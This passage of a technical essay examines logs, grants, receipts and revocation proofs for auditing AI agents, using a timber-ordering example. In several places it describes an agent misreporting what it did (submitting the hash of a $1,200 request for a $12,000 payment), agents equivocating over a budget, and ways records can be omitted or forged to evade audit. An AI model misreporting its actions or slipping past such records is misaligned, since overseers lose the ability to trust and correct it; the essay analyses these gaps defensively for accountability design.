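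An agent can pass on authority under OAuth by exchanging its token for one with a narrower scope, but it is hard to prove to an outsider that the new scope is narrower. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a proposal for agents that work across organisations, notes that often only the issuer's policy enforces the narrowing. The sawmill would then have to trust the furniture maker's authorisation server, with which it may have no agreement.

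The working group that maintains OAuth is reconsidering some of its assumptions. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the group held a series of online meetings in September and scheduled more for October, partly because agents now act with less direct human involvement. The proposals under discussion vary in maturity, and discussing them does not make them standards.

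Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses a more specific kind of grant, called a mandate. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes it as a signed authorisation tied to the transaction's contents by a hash. Suppose the furniture maker approves a basket of 500 boards. If the agent then tries to pay for 5,000, the new basket's hash will not match the one in the mandate. The mandate is also tied to a key, so a thief who copies it cannot use it without the key. Lan and colleagues have proposed an addition to AP2 that makes each mandate work only once.

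A mandate for one basket would have prevented the timber mistake if the furniture maker had checked the basket before approving it. But each purchase needs its own mandate, so a log of mandates would grow about as fast as a log of purchases.

Neither AP2 nor OAuth requires anyone to put grants in a public log, and the definition by South and colleagues does not mention one. The counterparty checks the grants it receives, and the principal has no independent list of the grants others have issued in its name.

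A public log would not enforce monthly limits either. Suppose the furniture maker's grant also covered a second sawmill, and the agent placed a $15,000 order with each in the same minute. Both sawmills would see a valid grant with a $20,000 limit, and neither would see the other's order. The protocol in *Provable Authority* requires a running service that keeps count of spending. It reserves the money for each order against the limit before issuing a single-use credential, so the second request would fail.

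### A revoked grant that still looks valid

Suppose the purchasing agent passes some of its authority to a haulage firm's agent, which adds timber to an order when a lorry has room. Grant A is the furniture maker's original grant to the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent then signs grant B, which lets the haulage agent order up to 200 boards at a time from the sawmill until 30 June. Both grants are in a public log.

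In May the haulage agent orders 150 boards and sends the sawmill both grants with their inclusion proofs. The sawmill checks the signatures and confirms that grant A permits delegation. It then checks that grant B stays within the scope, limit and dates of grant A, and that the haulage agent holds the key named in grant B. All the checks pass, so the sawmill ships the boards.

At noon on 3 June the furniture maker has a dispute with the company that runs its purchasing agent, and logs a revocation of grant A. Grant B depends on grant A, so it should lapse too. At three o'clock the haulage agent sends the sawmill a new order with the same two grants and the same inclusion proofs, and they all still pass the sawmill's checks. This happens because the log is append-only, so grant A will always be in it, and the revocation is a separate entry that the haulage agent has not sent.

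The sawmill needs proof that no revocation exists. An ordinary log cannot provide a short proof, because it stores entries in order of arrival and a revocation could be anywhere after grant A. The sawmill would have to read every later entry.

One solution is for the log operator to keep a second Merkle tree, with the numbers of all revoked grants in ascending order. Say grant A is number 1060, and on the morning of 3 June the tree contains these four numbers:

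```
position           1      2      3      4
revoked grant    1022   1041   1077   1103
```

The operator sends inclusion proofs showing that 1041 and 1077 are at positions 2 and 3. The list is sorted and these positions are adjacent, so grant 1060 is not on it. Once 1060 is revoked, it is listed between the two, so the operator can no longer produce this proof for the new tree.

The sawmill still has to check when the proof was made. A proof made at 11:50 remains mathematically valid at three o'clock, but it shows only that nobody had revoked the grant by 11:50. The sawmill could insist on a checkpoint no more than ten minutes old. It would also need a separate proof for each grant in the chain. If it kept these proofs with the order, it could show a year later that the log contained no revocation when it accepted the order.

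The sorted tree also needs monitors. New numbers go into the middle of the list, so an ordinary consistency proof does not work on it. Monitors have to compare the tree with the main log to check that it is properly sorted and that the operator has not left out a revocation.

More simply, the issuer can sign a short-lived statement that the grant is still active. Like the status tokens in ANS, the statement may not reflect a recent revocation, and the sawmill has to trust the issuer.

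Revocation gets more complicated when an agent has authority from several sources. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that can revoke a single link in a network of delegations. An agent keeps its access as long as another independent path remains valid. If the furniture maker's workshop manager had separately authorised the haulage agent, revoking grant A would not stop the agent. With a searchable log, the furniture maker could at least find the second grant.

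### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been considering whether to start a working group on auditing agents. The proposal is called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes separate records for conversations with users, actions, delegations and changes in authorisation. A delegation record names the party that gives authority, the party that receives it, the scope of that authority, and any constraints, such as an expiry time. A revocation counts as a change in authorisation. An auditor can replay these changes to work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

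The draft's sample records, which share a trace identifier marking them as part of the same run, show what such an auditor might find. At 10:00 an agent creates an event in a user's calendar, but the user doesn't upgrade its access from reading the calendar to writing in it until 10:02. At 10:01 the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email, although no sample record shows the agent receiving that permission itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz present the samples only as illustrations, so these discrepancies are probably oversights, but in a real run both would need explaining.

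Replaying the changes works only if none is missing, and the draft does not describe a way to prove that no revocation exists. The draft is meant for audits after the fact and does not cover real-time enforcement, so it would not help the sawmill decide what to do at three o'clock. Public logging is optional. Participants can register records through SCITT, a proposed internet standard for logging signed statements, or use no log. They can also let each agent's operator keep the records, which, according to the draft, requires more trust in the operator.

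In May, Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated a proposed charter, which Brooks (2026) quotes in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. Under the charter, the group would produce an architecture, record formats, extensions to existing protocols and deployment advice. The group would not set auditing policies, so it would not decide who has to log a grant. Kühlewind told Brooks that the group would also rely on others for identifiers.

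Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the charter, asked for guidance on chains in which one step relies on cookies, API keys or custom session tokens instead of OAuth. A poorly documented step leaves the record of the whole chain incomplete. If the haulage agent logged in with the furniture maker's password, for example, there would be no grant B to record.

In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested an IETF session. Its proponents were Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but a session took place at IETF 127, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. It was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to gauge interest in new work. The agenda barred presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter,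 followed by ten minutes for questions to the room.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists the session among that week's meetings on agent identity. It is not clear how the attendees answered or whether a working group will follow. The architecture is still an individual draft with no formal standing as a standard. Flanagan also points out that a service can often establish that an agent has authority without learning who granted it, whereas a public log that named every principal would reveal this to everyone.

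### Harm within the limits, broad grants and stolen keys

The grant at the start of this section would have stopped the order for 5,000 boards in the timber dispute, because the sawmill could have seen the limit of 1,000. But an order for 900 boards would have been within the grant. If that order was also a mistake, the log would show that the sawmill was entitled to accept it, but not who made the mistake.

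Kühlewind and Birkholz give a similar example, in which a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Three agents handled the booking, and any of them might be at fault. To find out which, an auditor would need the user's instruction and records of what each agent did, as well as the grants.

A grant can also be too broad to be informative. If the furniture maker had authorised its agent to "handle purchasing" until further notice, the sawmill would learn only that the agent may buy things. Principals have reason to write broad grants because a narrow one means an interruption each time the agent needs to do something slightly different. Loosemore sees this as the part of the problem that is new with agents: people give instructions in everyday language, and somebody has to translate them into precise limits that an outside service can verify.

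Cryptography can stop a sub-agent from receiving more authority than the original grant contains, but it can't ensure that the original grant is narrow enough. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that the choice of scope may itself depend on a model. A log could reject grants that lack an amount or an expiry date, but a grant for $10 million until 2040 would satisfy that rule.

A stolen agent key is harder to notice than a stolen principal's key. A thief with the furniture maker's own key would have to log a new grant before dealing with a sawmill that accepts only logged grants, and the furniture maker could see that it never made that grant. A thief with the agent's key can use the existing grant, so the furniture maker would recognise every entry in the log. The log wouldn't reveal a hijacked agent either, because the agent keeps its key and grants while following an attacker's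 instructions.

The first warning would probably be an invoice for timber that nobody ordered. The furniture maker could then revoke the grant, and a sawmill that required a checkpoint no more than ten minutes old would soon refuse orders made under it. Until then, the main protection is the limit in the grant. Loosemore also advises services to set their own caps and to ask the person for fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible. Confirmation would help here as long as the thief could not answer the request too.

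## Recording what an agent did: records signed by its operator and receipts signed by its counterparty

A grant shows what an agent was allowed to do, but establishing what it did requires a record made at the time. The value of that record depends mostly on who signed it.

Suppose the furniture maker owes the sawmill $1,200 for 100 boards. On the morning of 4 May, the furniture maker's purchasing agent tells a payment service to pay the bill, and $12,000 leaves the furniture maker's account. The agent's grant allows it to spend up to $20,000 a month, so nothing stops the payment. The software company that runs the agent insists that the agent requested $1,200, while the payment service insists that it requested $12,000. The payment service is right, but the furniture maker has no way of knowing that.

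Today the evidence would probably come from the software company. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) lists five commercial products that collect traces from inside the agent's own process. Figuera objects that, in this arrangement, the code that misbehaves also records its own behaviour.

### When the agent or its operator signs

In some designs, such as the open-source Agent Passport System in Figuera's survey, the agent signs its own records. The signature stops anyone without the agent's key from inventing a record in its name, and it exposes later edits. But it does little for the furniture maker. If the agent misread the bill, or a hidden instruction in a document misled it, the same faulty software writes the record. The software company also hosts the agent, so it can normally use the agent's key to sign any record.

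A separate recording program with its own key protects against a faulty agent but not against a dishonest operator. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes such a recorder and concedes that whoever holds its signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. In tests, the system rejected all three types of tampering tried on finished records. It also logged every expected call to a model or tool, but its records covered only 65% of the evidence streams that ten test scenarios should have produced, because it did not yet capture some kinds of event.

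An outside log gives an operator's signed record a date that the operator can't change. Suppose the software company registers a record of a $12,000 request at 10:05 on 4 May, three minutes after the payment. When the furniture maker complains the next day, the company can't replace the record with one for $1,200. At 10:05 the company didn't know there would be a dispute, so it had little reason to lie. This is the best argument for logs of operator-signed records, since most disputes begin after the event. Such a log doesn't help against an operator that intends to cheat from the start.

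### SCITT and the independent custodian

Several 2026 proposals for such records build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), which began as a way to log signed statements about software and other goods. The IETF published the SCITT architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026.

An issuer signs a statement naming itself and the subject, then submits it to a transparency service, SCITT's term for a log operator. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a registration receipt, a signed proof that the log contains the statement. Anyone with the statement and the registration receipt can check both signatures without contacting the issuer. SCITT leaves the contents of the statement to separate documents called profiles.

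Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, makes the agent operator the issuer. An "evidence custodian" runs the log, and it must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. A shortened record of the payment might look like this:

```
action           payment_execution
agent            purchasing-agent-7
operator         the software company
authority        scope and expiry of the token in use
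input            SHA256:31f0...
outcome          completed, SHA256:c84d...
number           412
previous record  SHA256:09be...
```

The input and outcome appear as hashes, so the custodian sees the amount only if the operator adds an optional summary. To prove the amount later, someone has to produce the original text and show that it matches the hash.

The last two lines form a hash chain. The operator computes the chain hash of record 412 by hashing together the hash of the record's contents, the chain hash of record 411, the time and the agent's identifier. A change to record 300 would therefore alter every chain hash from 300 onwards. The custodian must check that each new record fits the chain before admitting it. Each agent has its own chain, and an agent that does several things at once has to queue its records because each chain hash depends on the previous one.

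Numbering the records exposes some omissions. If the software company hands over records 411 and 413, the furniture maker can see that 412 is missing. But if the payment never reached the recording software, the next action gets the number 412 and no number is missing. Emirdag claims too much in arguing that a gap in the numbers is evidence of suppression "even if the pipeline itself is compromised", since whoever controls the recorder can leave an action out before it gets a number. Emirdag also allows the custodian to number records as they arrive, and then an action that the operator never submits cannot leave a gap.

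A chain also takes more work to check than a Merkle tree. To confirm that record 412 belongs to the same history as record 10,000, a checker must follow the 9,588 links between them, whereas an inclusion proof in a tree of 10,000 records takes 14 hashes.

If the software company and the custodian collude, they can invent, suppress or alter records, which Emirdag calls the fundamental limit of any evidence system with two parties. The log is not public because the profile requires custodians to restrict access, so the furniture maker would need permission to look up its own payment. This version of the draft expired on 15 October 2026.

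### When a gateway signs

A gateway is a program that every call from the agent to the outside world must pass through. It records the request actually sent, even if the agent reports something different. In the payment dispute, the gateway's record would show $12,000 even if the agent's own trace showed $1,200. That would help the software company catch its agent's mistake. It would help the furniture maker less, because the software company usually runs the gateway and holds its signing key. Pipelock, a gateway product in Figuera's survey, lists signing by an independent third party as a future feature.

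Two other SCITT profiles assume a control point of this kind. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes one signed record for each action that reaches the point where the operator's software allows or refuses it. Each record carries one of seven verdicts, such as "allowed", "blocked" or "executed". "Executed" means only that the gateway sent the request or tried to, so an "executed" verdict on a payment doesn't show that any money moved.

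The record can also name someone as the approver of the action, but it passes the same checks whether or not that person approved it. The software company could write that the furniture maker's owner had approved the $12,000 payment even if the owner had never heard of it, and the signature would prove only that the company wrote the record.

Toraman's records form a hash chain too, but he points out that a chain doesn't reveal whether records are missing from its end. If the payment was the agent's last action of the day, the software company could leave it out and hand over the rest, and the furniture maker would see an unbroken series of records. Registration in an outside log helps if the furniture maker asks the log for the latest record, but not if it relies on whatever registration receipts the software company chooses to pass on.

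These proposals had mostly not been put into practice by August 2026. Toraman's reference software left out fields that a SCITT log requires, so a log could reject its records. Nobody had published a reproducible demonstration of registering one of these records with an outside log.

*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) focuses on the difference between sending a request and knowing that it worked. The operator must mark the payment as "dispatched" until it has seen a response, and may mark it "confirmed" only if the record includes a hash of that response. The record must also state whether the gateway observed the payment itself or relied on a report from the software that made it. This prevents an honest but careless system from presenting an attempt as a success. A dishonest operator can still hash a made-up response, and the furniture maker would discover this only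 by getting the real response from the payment service. In June, Mih was preparing an extension for statements by counterparties.

The profiles also differ on which actions to record. Emirdag requires a record for each "material action", which includes moving money, changing a contract, reading regulated data, making a decision that affects someone's rights, and changing an outside system in a way that is hard to undo. This keeps routine searches out of the log, although the operator decides which actions qualify. Mih requires a record of every verdict, including refusals, because a log of successes cannot show that the controls ever worked. If a hijacked agent tried forty times to pay a stranger and the gateway blocked every attempt, Mih's log would contain all forty refusals, while under Emirdag's rule the operator could argue that there was nothing to record because no money moved.

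An operator can also do without a custodian by publishing hashes of its records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that groups an agent's actions into batches of 100 and puts one 32-byte hash for each batch on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 actions. In tests on records it had already captured, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered record and every attempt to show two histories. The design does not try to ensure that every action reaches the recorder, and nobody can trust entries written after an attacker takes over the machine. The blockchain also holds only the hashes, so if the software company refused to hand over its record of 4 May, the published hash would show that some batch of records existed, but not whether the agent had asked for $12,000.

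### When the owner runs the machine

The furniture maker could avoid relying on the software company by running the agent on its own computer. Zhang designed for this case. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks each action against the agent's permissions and budget before logging it. The owner can also require a person's approval for certain kinds of action, and the log keeps both the request and the answer. If the furniture maker had required approval for payments, its owner might have spotted the extra zero.

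But the agent carries out the payment itself, then submits hashes of what it sent and received to the kernel. The kernel checks that the hashes have the right format, but not that they match the actual messages. An agent that asked for $12,000 could submit the hash of a request for $1,200.

Zhang compares this to Certificate Transparency (CT), where logs also record a certificate authority's claims without checking them, but leaves out an important difference. A certificate in a CT log has the same contents as the one browsers accept, so an attacker cannot log a harmless certificate and use a harmful one instead. The log entry for a payment only describes the payment, which goes through even if the description is inaccurate.

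Zhang's kernel doesn't log the actions it refuses. In one test it received twenty actions, logged the fifteen that were within bounds and rejected the other five without an entry. Zhang argues that an agent can't keep testing its limits because each attempt uses up some of its budget. But in the procedure Zhang describes, the kernel rejects a forbidden action before it calculates how much budget to deduct, so those attempts appear to use none. Zhang mentions logging rejections as a possible option, and it seems worth turning on.

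Given these limits, the furniture maker could use the record itself, but the payment service would have little reason to accept it as evidence unless an outside party had kept a checkpoint from 4 May. Even then, the agent might have misreported the payment.

### When the called service signs

Figuera instead proposes taking the record from the service that received the call. The payment service receives the request directly, and the software company can't forge the payment service's signature. Figuera's protocol, Sello, puts these signed records in a log that the furniture maker can search.

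The furniture maker creates an encryption key pair and keeps the private key. The issuer of the agent's authorisation token puts the public key and a list of logs in the token, then signs it. The agent has to show this token to every service it calls. It can't replace the furniture maker's key, because that would invalidate the issuer's signature.

On 4 May the payment service receives the token and the request. It checks the issuer's signature, takes the furniture maker's key out of the token and makes the payment. It then writes a short account of what happened, encrypts it with that key, signs the result with its own key and sends it to one of the listed logs, which returns an inclusion proof. The service can answer the agent before it does the logging, so the payment doesn't have to wait. The receipt contains roughly the following:

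```
readable by anyone    the payment service's key number
                      hash of the agent's token
                      address of the log
encrypted             type of action
                      hash of the request
                      hash of the response
                      result: success
                      time: 4 May 2026, 10:02
signed by             the payment service
```

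Later, the furniture maker hashes its copy of the token and asks each log for entries with that hash. For each entry returned, it confirms that the receipt names the log the entry came from and checks the inclusion proof against a root that independent witnesses have countersigned. It then looks up the payment service's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the account with its own private key. The log operator can't read the account, but outsiders can learn from the unencrypted part which services an agent has used.

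The decrypted account still contains only a hash of the request. The furniture maker can write out the request with each amount and hash both versions. The $12,000 version will match if the furniture maker knows the rest of the request exactly. But if the request included a random reference number it has never seen, neither version will match, and it will have to ask the payment service for the full text. Hashing that text would then confirm that it was the one the service had committed to on 4 May.

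Sello also has a safeguard in case a service's key is stolen. The thief could backdate a forged receipt to before the theft, so Sello uses the time when the log added the entry instead of the time written in the receipt. It rejects anything added after the key was revoked, but still accepts forgeries added between the theft and the revocation.

The protocol assumes that the furniture maker has an exact copy of every token its agent uses, because it can't search for the receipts without them. It also assumes that the software company doesn't issue the tokens. If it did, it could put its own encryption key in them, and the protection against swapped keys would fail. A separate issuer would have to handle the tokens and send copies to the furniture maker.

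The larger problem is that the payment service is a party to this dispute. Suppose it received a request for $1,200 and added the zero itself. It could then sign a receipt for a $12,000 request that the agent never made, and the software company would have no signed evidence against it. Figuera presents the service as an independent witness, which is reasonable when the question is whether the agent misbehaved. But when the service may have made the mistake, its receipt is no more independent than the software company's record.

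### The cost of a Sello receipt

Figuera timed the reference software on an Apple M2 laptop. The test created a token, made and signed a receipt, passed it to a mock log in the same program, and then checked and decrypted it as the owner would. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28, where each figure is the median of the medians from ten series of 1,000 repetitions, run after a warm-up. The times exclude network delays and the work of a real log. Each receipt was 467 bytes long regardless of the size of the action, because it records requests and responses only as hashes.

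Signing therefore takes little computation. About a hundred processor cores running around the clock could produce receipts for the 20 billion calls a day imagined earlier. Storage is harder, since those receipts would take up 9.3 terabytes a day.

Figuera, who published the design in May 2026, reported that no service was producing these receipts yet and that services had no reason to start. This is a problem for any log that depends on the receipts.

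### What a search for receipts can miss

An agent that calls no participating service produces no receipts. The furniture maker would see an empty log and couldn't tell whether the agent had done nothing or had used only services outside the scheme. Figuera calls this the suppression attack, but at the current level of adoption every agent's log would be empty even without an attacker.

Figuera suggests that chosen services could send regular "heartbeat" receipts during a session, whether or not the agent calls them. A missing heartbeat would be a sign that someone was blocking receipts. Heartbeats would not reveal a payment through any other service. Figuera has not specified or built the idea.

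Services can also collude with the agent operator. If the software company and the payment service agreed to hide the real request, they could log a false receipt with a valid signature. Figuera argues that a real transaction often involves several services, all of which would have to collude. In the payment dispute, the sawmill could confirm that $12,000 arrived but not how much the agent had asked for, so its receipt would not settle the dispute.

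The remaining gap is that the log's search function can omit receipts. Suppose the agent made twenty payments in May and the furniture maker asks for all the receipts under its token. The log returns only ten, and the one from 4 May is missing. All ten have valid signatures and inclusion proofs, and nothing shows that another ten exist. The omission could be accidental. Figuera chose Sigstore's Rekor as the first public log to support, but Rekor does not index entries by the hash of a token. Finding them would require a separate index, which could be incomplete.

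Figuera offers three remedies. A log could sign a statement that its answer is complete up to a certain entry, which would give the furniture maker evidence if the answer proved incomplete. Services could send each receipt to several logs, so that hiding one would require all of them to withhold it. The owner could also download the whole log and search it independently, but a furniture maker could not handle 9.3 terabytes a day.

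The sorted tree described earlier for revoked grants would probably work better. If the log operator also kept receipts in order of their token hashes, the furniture maker's twenty receipts would be next to each other, and the operator could not leave out ten of them without breaking the proof. This tree would need monitors too.

### When both sides sign

The operator's record and the counterparty's receipt are each signed by a party with its own interests, and they are much stronger evidence when tied together. In Signet, an open-source project for tool servers, the server signs its response with its own key, in addition to the signature on the agent's side. Figuera describes this arrangement but scores Signet as lacking a signature from the receiving service, which seems to be a mistake. Signet does not use a public log.

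Separate signatures are not quite enough. If the software company signs a record for $1,200 and the payment service signs one for $12,000, the furniture maker knows that at least one is false but not which. In a better design, the software company would sign the request before sending it, and the payment service would refuse unsigned requests and include the hash of the signed request in its receipt.

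The dispute would then be easy to settle. If the software company had requested $12,000, the payment service could produce a request for that amount with the company's signature on it, and the company could not deny having sent it. If the payment service had added the zero, it could produce only a signed request for $1,200. Neither company could win by lying on its own, although someone could still steal the software company's key and sign requests with it.

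This depends on the two signers having different interests. Toraman notes that separate keys don't prove that the signers are independent. If the software company owned the payment service, the same managers could approve both signatures. Toraman proposes that whoever checks the records should use outside information to determine how the signers are related, and disregard a signer's own claim to be independent.

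Even an accurate record signed by the software company and an accurate receipt signed by the sawmill would not have settled the original timber dispute. The sawmill could confirm that the agent ordered 5,000 boards, but it never saw the furniture maker's instruction. Emirdag's record includes a hash of the agent's input, but the software company computes that hash. To settle the dispute, the furniture maker would have to sign its instructions as well. The software company could then clear itself by producing a signed instruction for 5,000 boards. If it had none, it would have to explain why the agent placed that order.

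## Recording what an agent has promised: detecting conflicting commitments

A commitment is a signed promise, by or for an agent, about what the agent will do. An order for timber is also a commitment, because it promises payment. Signatures can settle what the furniture maker's agent promised one sawmill. But the agent deals with many counterparties, and it equivocates if it promises them things it cannot deliver to all of them. A log operator can also equivocate, by showing different people different records, but having an honest operator does not by itself keep an agent's promises consistent.

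### A budget of 100 promised three times

Suppose the furniture maker gives its agent $100,000 to spend on timber in spring. On 2 March the agent promises to buy $40,000 of timber from each of three sawmills, A, B and C. Each sawmill checks the agent's signature and authority grant, sees that $40,000 is within the limit, and sets the timber aside. The agent has now promised $120,000, so at least one sawmill will not be paid in full.

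The sawmills would not discover the conflict by comparing their promises in pairs, because the budget covers the $80,000 promised to any two of them. Only someone who sees all three promises can find it. An equivocating log is easier to expose in this respect, since two conflicting checkpoints are enough.

A shared log puts the promises in one place. The entry for sawmill C might look like this:

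```
promised by        agent key SHA256:77d0...
resource           furniture.example/timber/spring-2026
total available    $100,000, as stated in the grant
amount promised    $40,000
promised to        sawmill C
expires            31 May 2026
```

Sawmill C looks up the resource, finds the promises to A and B, and sees that only $20,000 is left. It can turn the deal down or ask for a smaller one.

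This works only if a program can add up the promises. If the agent had promised B "most of our oak this spring", C could not work out what remained. Every promise against the budget must also carry the same resource name. The agent should not choose that name, because it could file C's promise under a new name and make the budget look untouched. The furniture maker can prevent this by putting the name and the total in the grant.

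The sawmills also have to agree on one log. Certificate Transparency can have many logs because a monitor can recognise a bad certificate in any of them. But if one log held $80,000 of an agent's promises and another held $40,000, neither would show a problem, even if the two together exceeded the agent's budget. The grant could name the log, but that log's operator would then have more power than any single Certificate Transparency log operator has.

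Finally, a promise should bind the agent only once it is in the log. Otherwise the agent could log its promises to A and B and privately send C a signed promise that conflicts with them. Under this rule, C knows that a signature alone isn't binding and asks for an inclusion proof, which shows that the promise is in the log. The rule also settles which promise prevails in a conflict, because earlier entries take priority, much as they do in public registers of secured loans.

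If sawmill A later cancels, the $40,000 promised to it becomes available again. Sawmill A should have to sign the entry that releases the money, because an agent that could sign its own releases could promise the same money repeatedly.

The spending counter in *Provable Authority* does similar arithmetic, but the sawmills would have to trust whoever runs the counter; with a log, they could do the sum themselves.

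### The race before the next checkpoint

Suppose the log has a merge delay of 24 hours, like most of the original CT logs. The agent submits its promises to A, B and C at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02, and sends each sawmill the log operator's signed promise to include the entry. At 10:05 all three sawmills check the latest checkpoint, from 9:00, find nothing promised against the budget, and start sawing. The next day's tree contains all three entries, and C learns that the agent had already made promises to A and B.

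The remedy is to wait until an entry is actually in the log. Clients of newer transparency logs already do this by checking inclusion proofs, according to Valsorda, a cryptography engineer. Sawmill C would wait for a checkpoint that covers its own entry, then add up every promise against the budget up to that point. This removes the race because the tree puts the entries in a single order, although the log operator chooses the order of entries that arrive close together.

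The wait can be short. *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes a registry that keeps a log for each of more than 600 agents and signs a checkpoint every five minutes. A sawmill can wait that long, but an agent buying computing time by the second probably can't. The draft also recommends that the registry sign a registration receipt as soon as it accepts an entry. If sawmill A held a receipt and its entry never appeared in the log, A could publish the receipt as evidence of the omission.

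### Proving that there is no fourth promise

Sawmill C has found the promises to A and B, but it also needs to know that there isn't one to a sawmill D. An ordinary Merkle log stores entries in order of arrival, so it can't provide a short proof that no such promise is recorded. The same limitation applies to revoked grants.

A verifiable map solves this by giving each name a fixed place in the tree. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* describes how to find it. C hashes the resource name to 256 bits and follows the tree down one level per bit, going left for 0 and right for 1. After 256 levels, C reaches the only place where the record for that name can be. The map operator could keep the list of promises against the spring budget there, along with their total. If nobody had promised anything, the operator could prove that the place was empty.

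The tree has 2^256 places, far too many to store, but nearly all are empty. Empty branches of the same height have the same hash, so the operator needs to store only the occupied parts. In a map with a billion names, C's proof would need about 30 hashes besides the standard ones for empty branches. Google's white paper on these structures calls proving absence "impractical" in a log but efficient in a map.

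However, a map has no short consistency proof. Its operator could delete B's promise at two o'clock, show C a total of $40,000, and restore the promise five minutes later. Transparency.dev's *Verifying Evolution of Logs vs Maps* calculates the size of a proof that a map has only grown. When M entries are added to a map of N names, the proof needs a number of hashes proportional to M times the logarithm of N. For a million additions to a map of a billion names, that is roughly 30 million hashes, or nearly a gigabyte. A log of the same size would need at most 31 hashes.

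A log-backed map reduces this problem by recording every change in an ordinary log first. An auditor can replay the log, rebuild the map and check that the roots match, so sawmill C doesn't have to. C still depends on someone doing this and reporting any mismatch. A related design, the verifiable index, lists where a given name's entries appear in a log. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* calls it an experiment and a "20% project", so it is too early for agent logs to depend on it.

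### Two ancestors from 2007

Computer scientists studied a version of the budget problem long before AI agents existed. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives the example of a computer with 10 units of storage to lend. It grants 5 units to one client and 8 to another. Each grant looks correct to the client that receives it, so the clients can detect the fault only if they cooperate.

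In PeerReview, each computer keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives. With each message it sends, it signs the number and chain hash of its latest entry. The recipient forwards this signed hash to other computers assigned to check the sender. These checkers request the part of the sender's log that covers all the signed hashes they have collected. If the sender kept a separate chain for each client, no single chain will match all the hashes, which proves the deception. If it kept one chain, the checkers replay the messages through a correct copy of the software, which would have refused the second grant.

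A simple program can check a budget by adding up the agent's promises, without replaying the agent's reasoning. Replay requires software that always responds to the same input in the same way, and many AI agents don't.

PeerReview's message traffic is a bigger obstacle. If the system must catch every fault, traffic grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits the network to hundreds of computers. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault makes PeerReview practical for much larger networks. PeerReview also finds faults only after they affect someone, so sawmill C might already have cut its timber. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that detection alone is not enough when the damage is irreversible, as when a cash machine pays out money.

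*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) describes how to prevent a computer from keeping two histories in the first place. The computer is given a small trusted component containing a log with numbered slots. It can fill the next slot but can never change a stored value. Anyone dealing with the computer can ask for a signed statement of what the last filled slot contains, and can include a random number in the request so that the computer can't reuse an old statement. If the furniture maker's agent had to store its promises this way, sawmill C could see from the last filled slot's number how many there were and then ask for the rest.

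The component has to run where whoever might cheat can't tamper with it. Chun and colleagues compare five places to put it, and only a separate service run by a trusted provider and dedicated hardware protect against a dishonest owner of the computer. The software company runs the furniture maker's agent, so a protected program on the company's own server would not reassure the sawmills. The component also doesn't enforce budgets, so it would store three promises of $40,000 even if together they exceeded the budget.

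Tulpa's *Witness Service* applies a similar idea to AI agents. Both parties to a message submit signed records to a shared Merkle tree, and the service rejects any record that doesn't continue the agent's existing hash chain, so the agent can't register two histories. But only the two parties to a message can retrieve its records, and everyone else sees hashes. Sawmill C could confirm that the promise it received was part of the agent's only registered history, but not find out what the agent had promised A and B.

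### Why a promise has to be seen

Visible promises can also benefit the party that makes them. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would then cost the buyer $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to them. A seller who sees the bet knows that the buyer won't go higher, and should accept $16,000 if that is better than no sale. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer has only given up the freedom to compromise.

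Schelling also considers bargaining by letter, where each side can sign a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, leaving them committed to incompatible prices. The merge delay creates the same problem for agents, because each can make a commitment before the other's appears in the log.

A public log makes an agent's promises visible but provides no penalty for breaking them, so the penalty has to come from elsewhere. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) discusses commitment devices, which are mechanisms that can enforce promises. One is escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part. Another is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes a payment when certain conditions are met.

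Escrow would solve the budget problem without a public log. Once the agent had deposited $40,000 each for A and B, it would have only $20,000 left for C. But the furniture maker would have to lock up the money for months, and escrow can't hold a promise to buy oak from nobody else. A log is more useful for promises like that, if breaking them has consequences such as a lawsuit or lost business.

Some game theorists doubt that committing first still helps when the commitment is observed even slightly imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that a small chance that the second player misreads the first player's move can remove the advantage of committing first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim with a game in which a leader and then a follower each choose S or C. Payoffs are in German marks, with the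 leader's listed first.

| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader should choose S. The follower's best reply is also S, and the leader gets 4.80. If the leader chose C, the follower would reply with C, and the leader would get 3.20.

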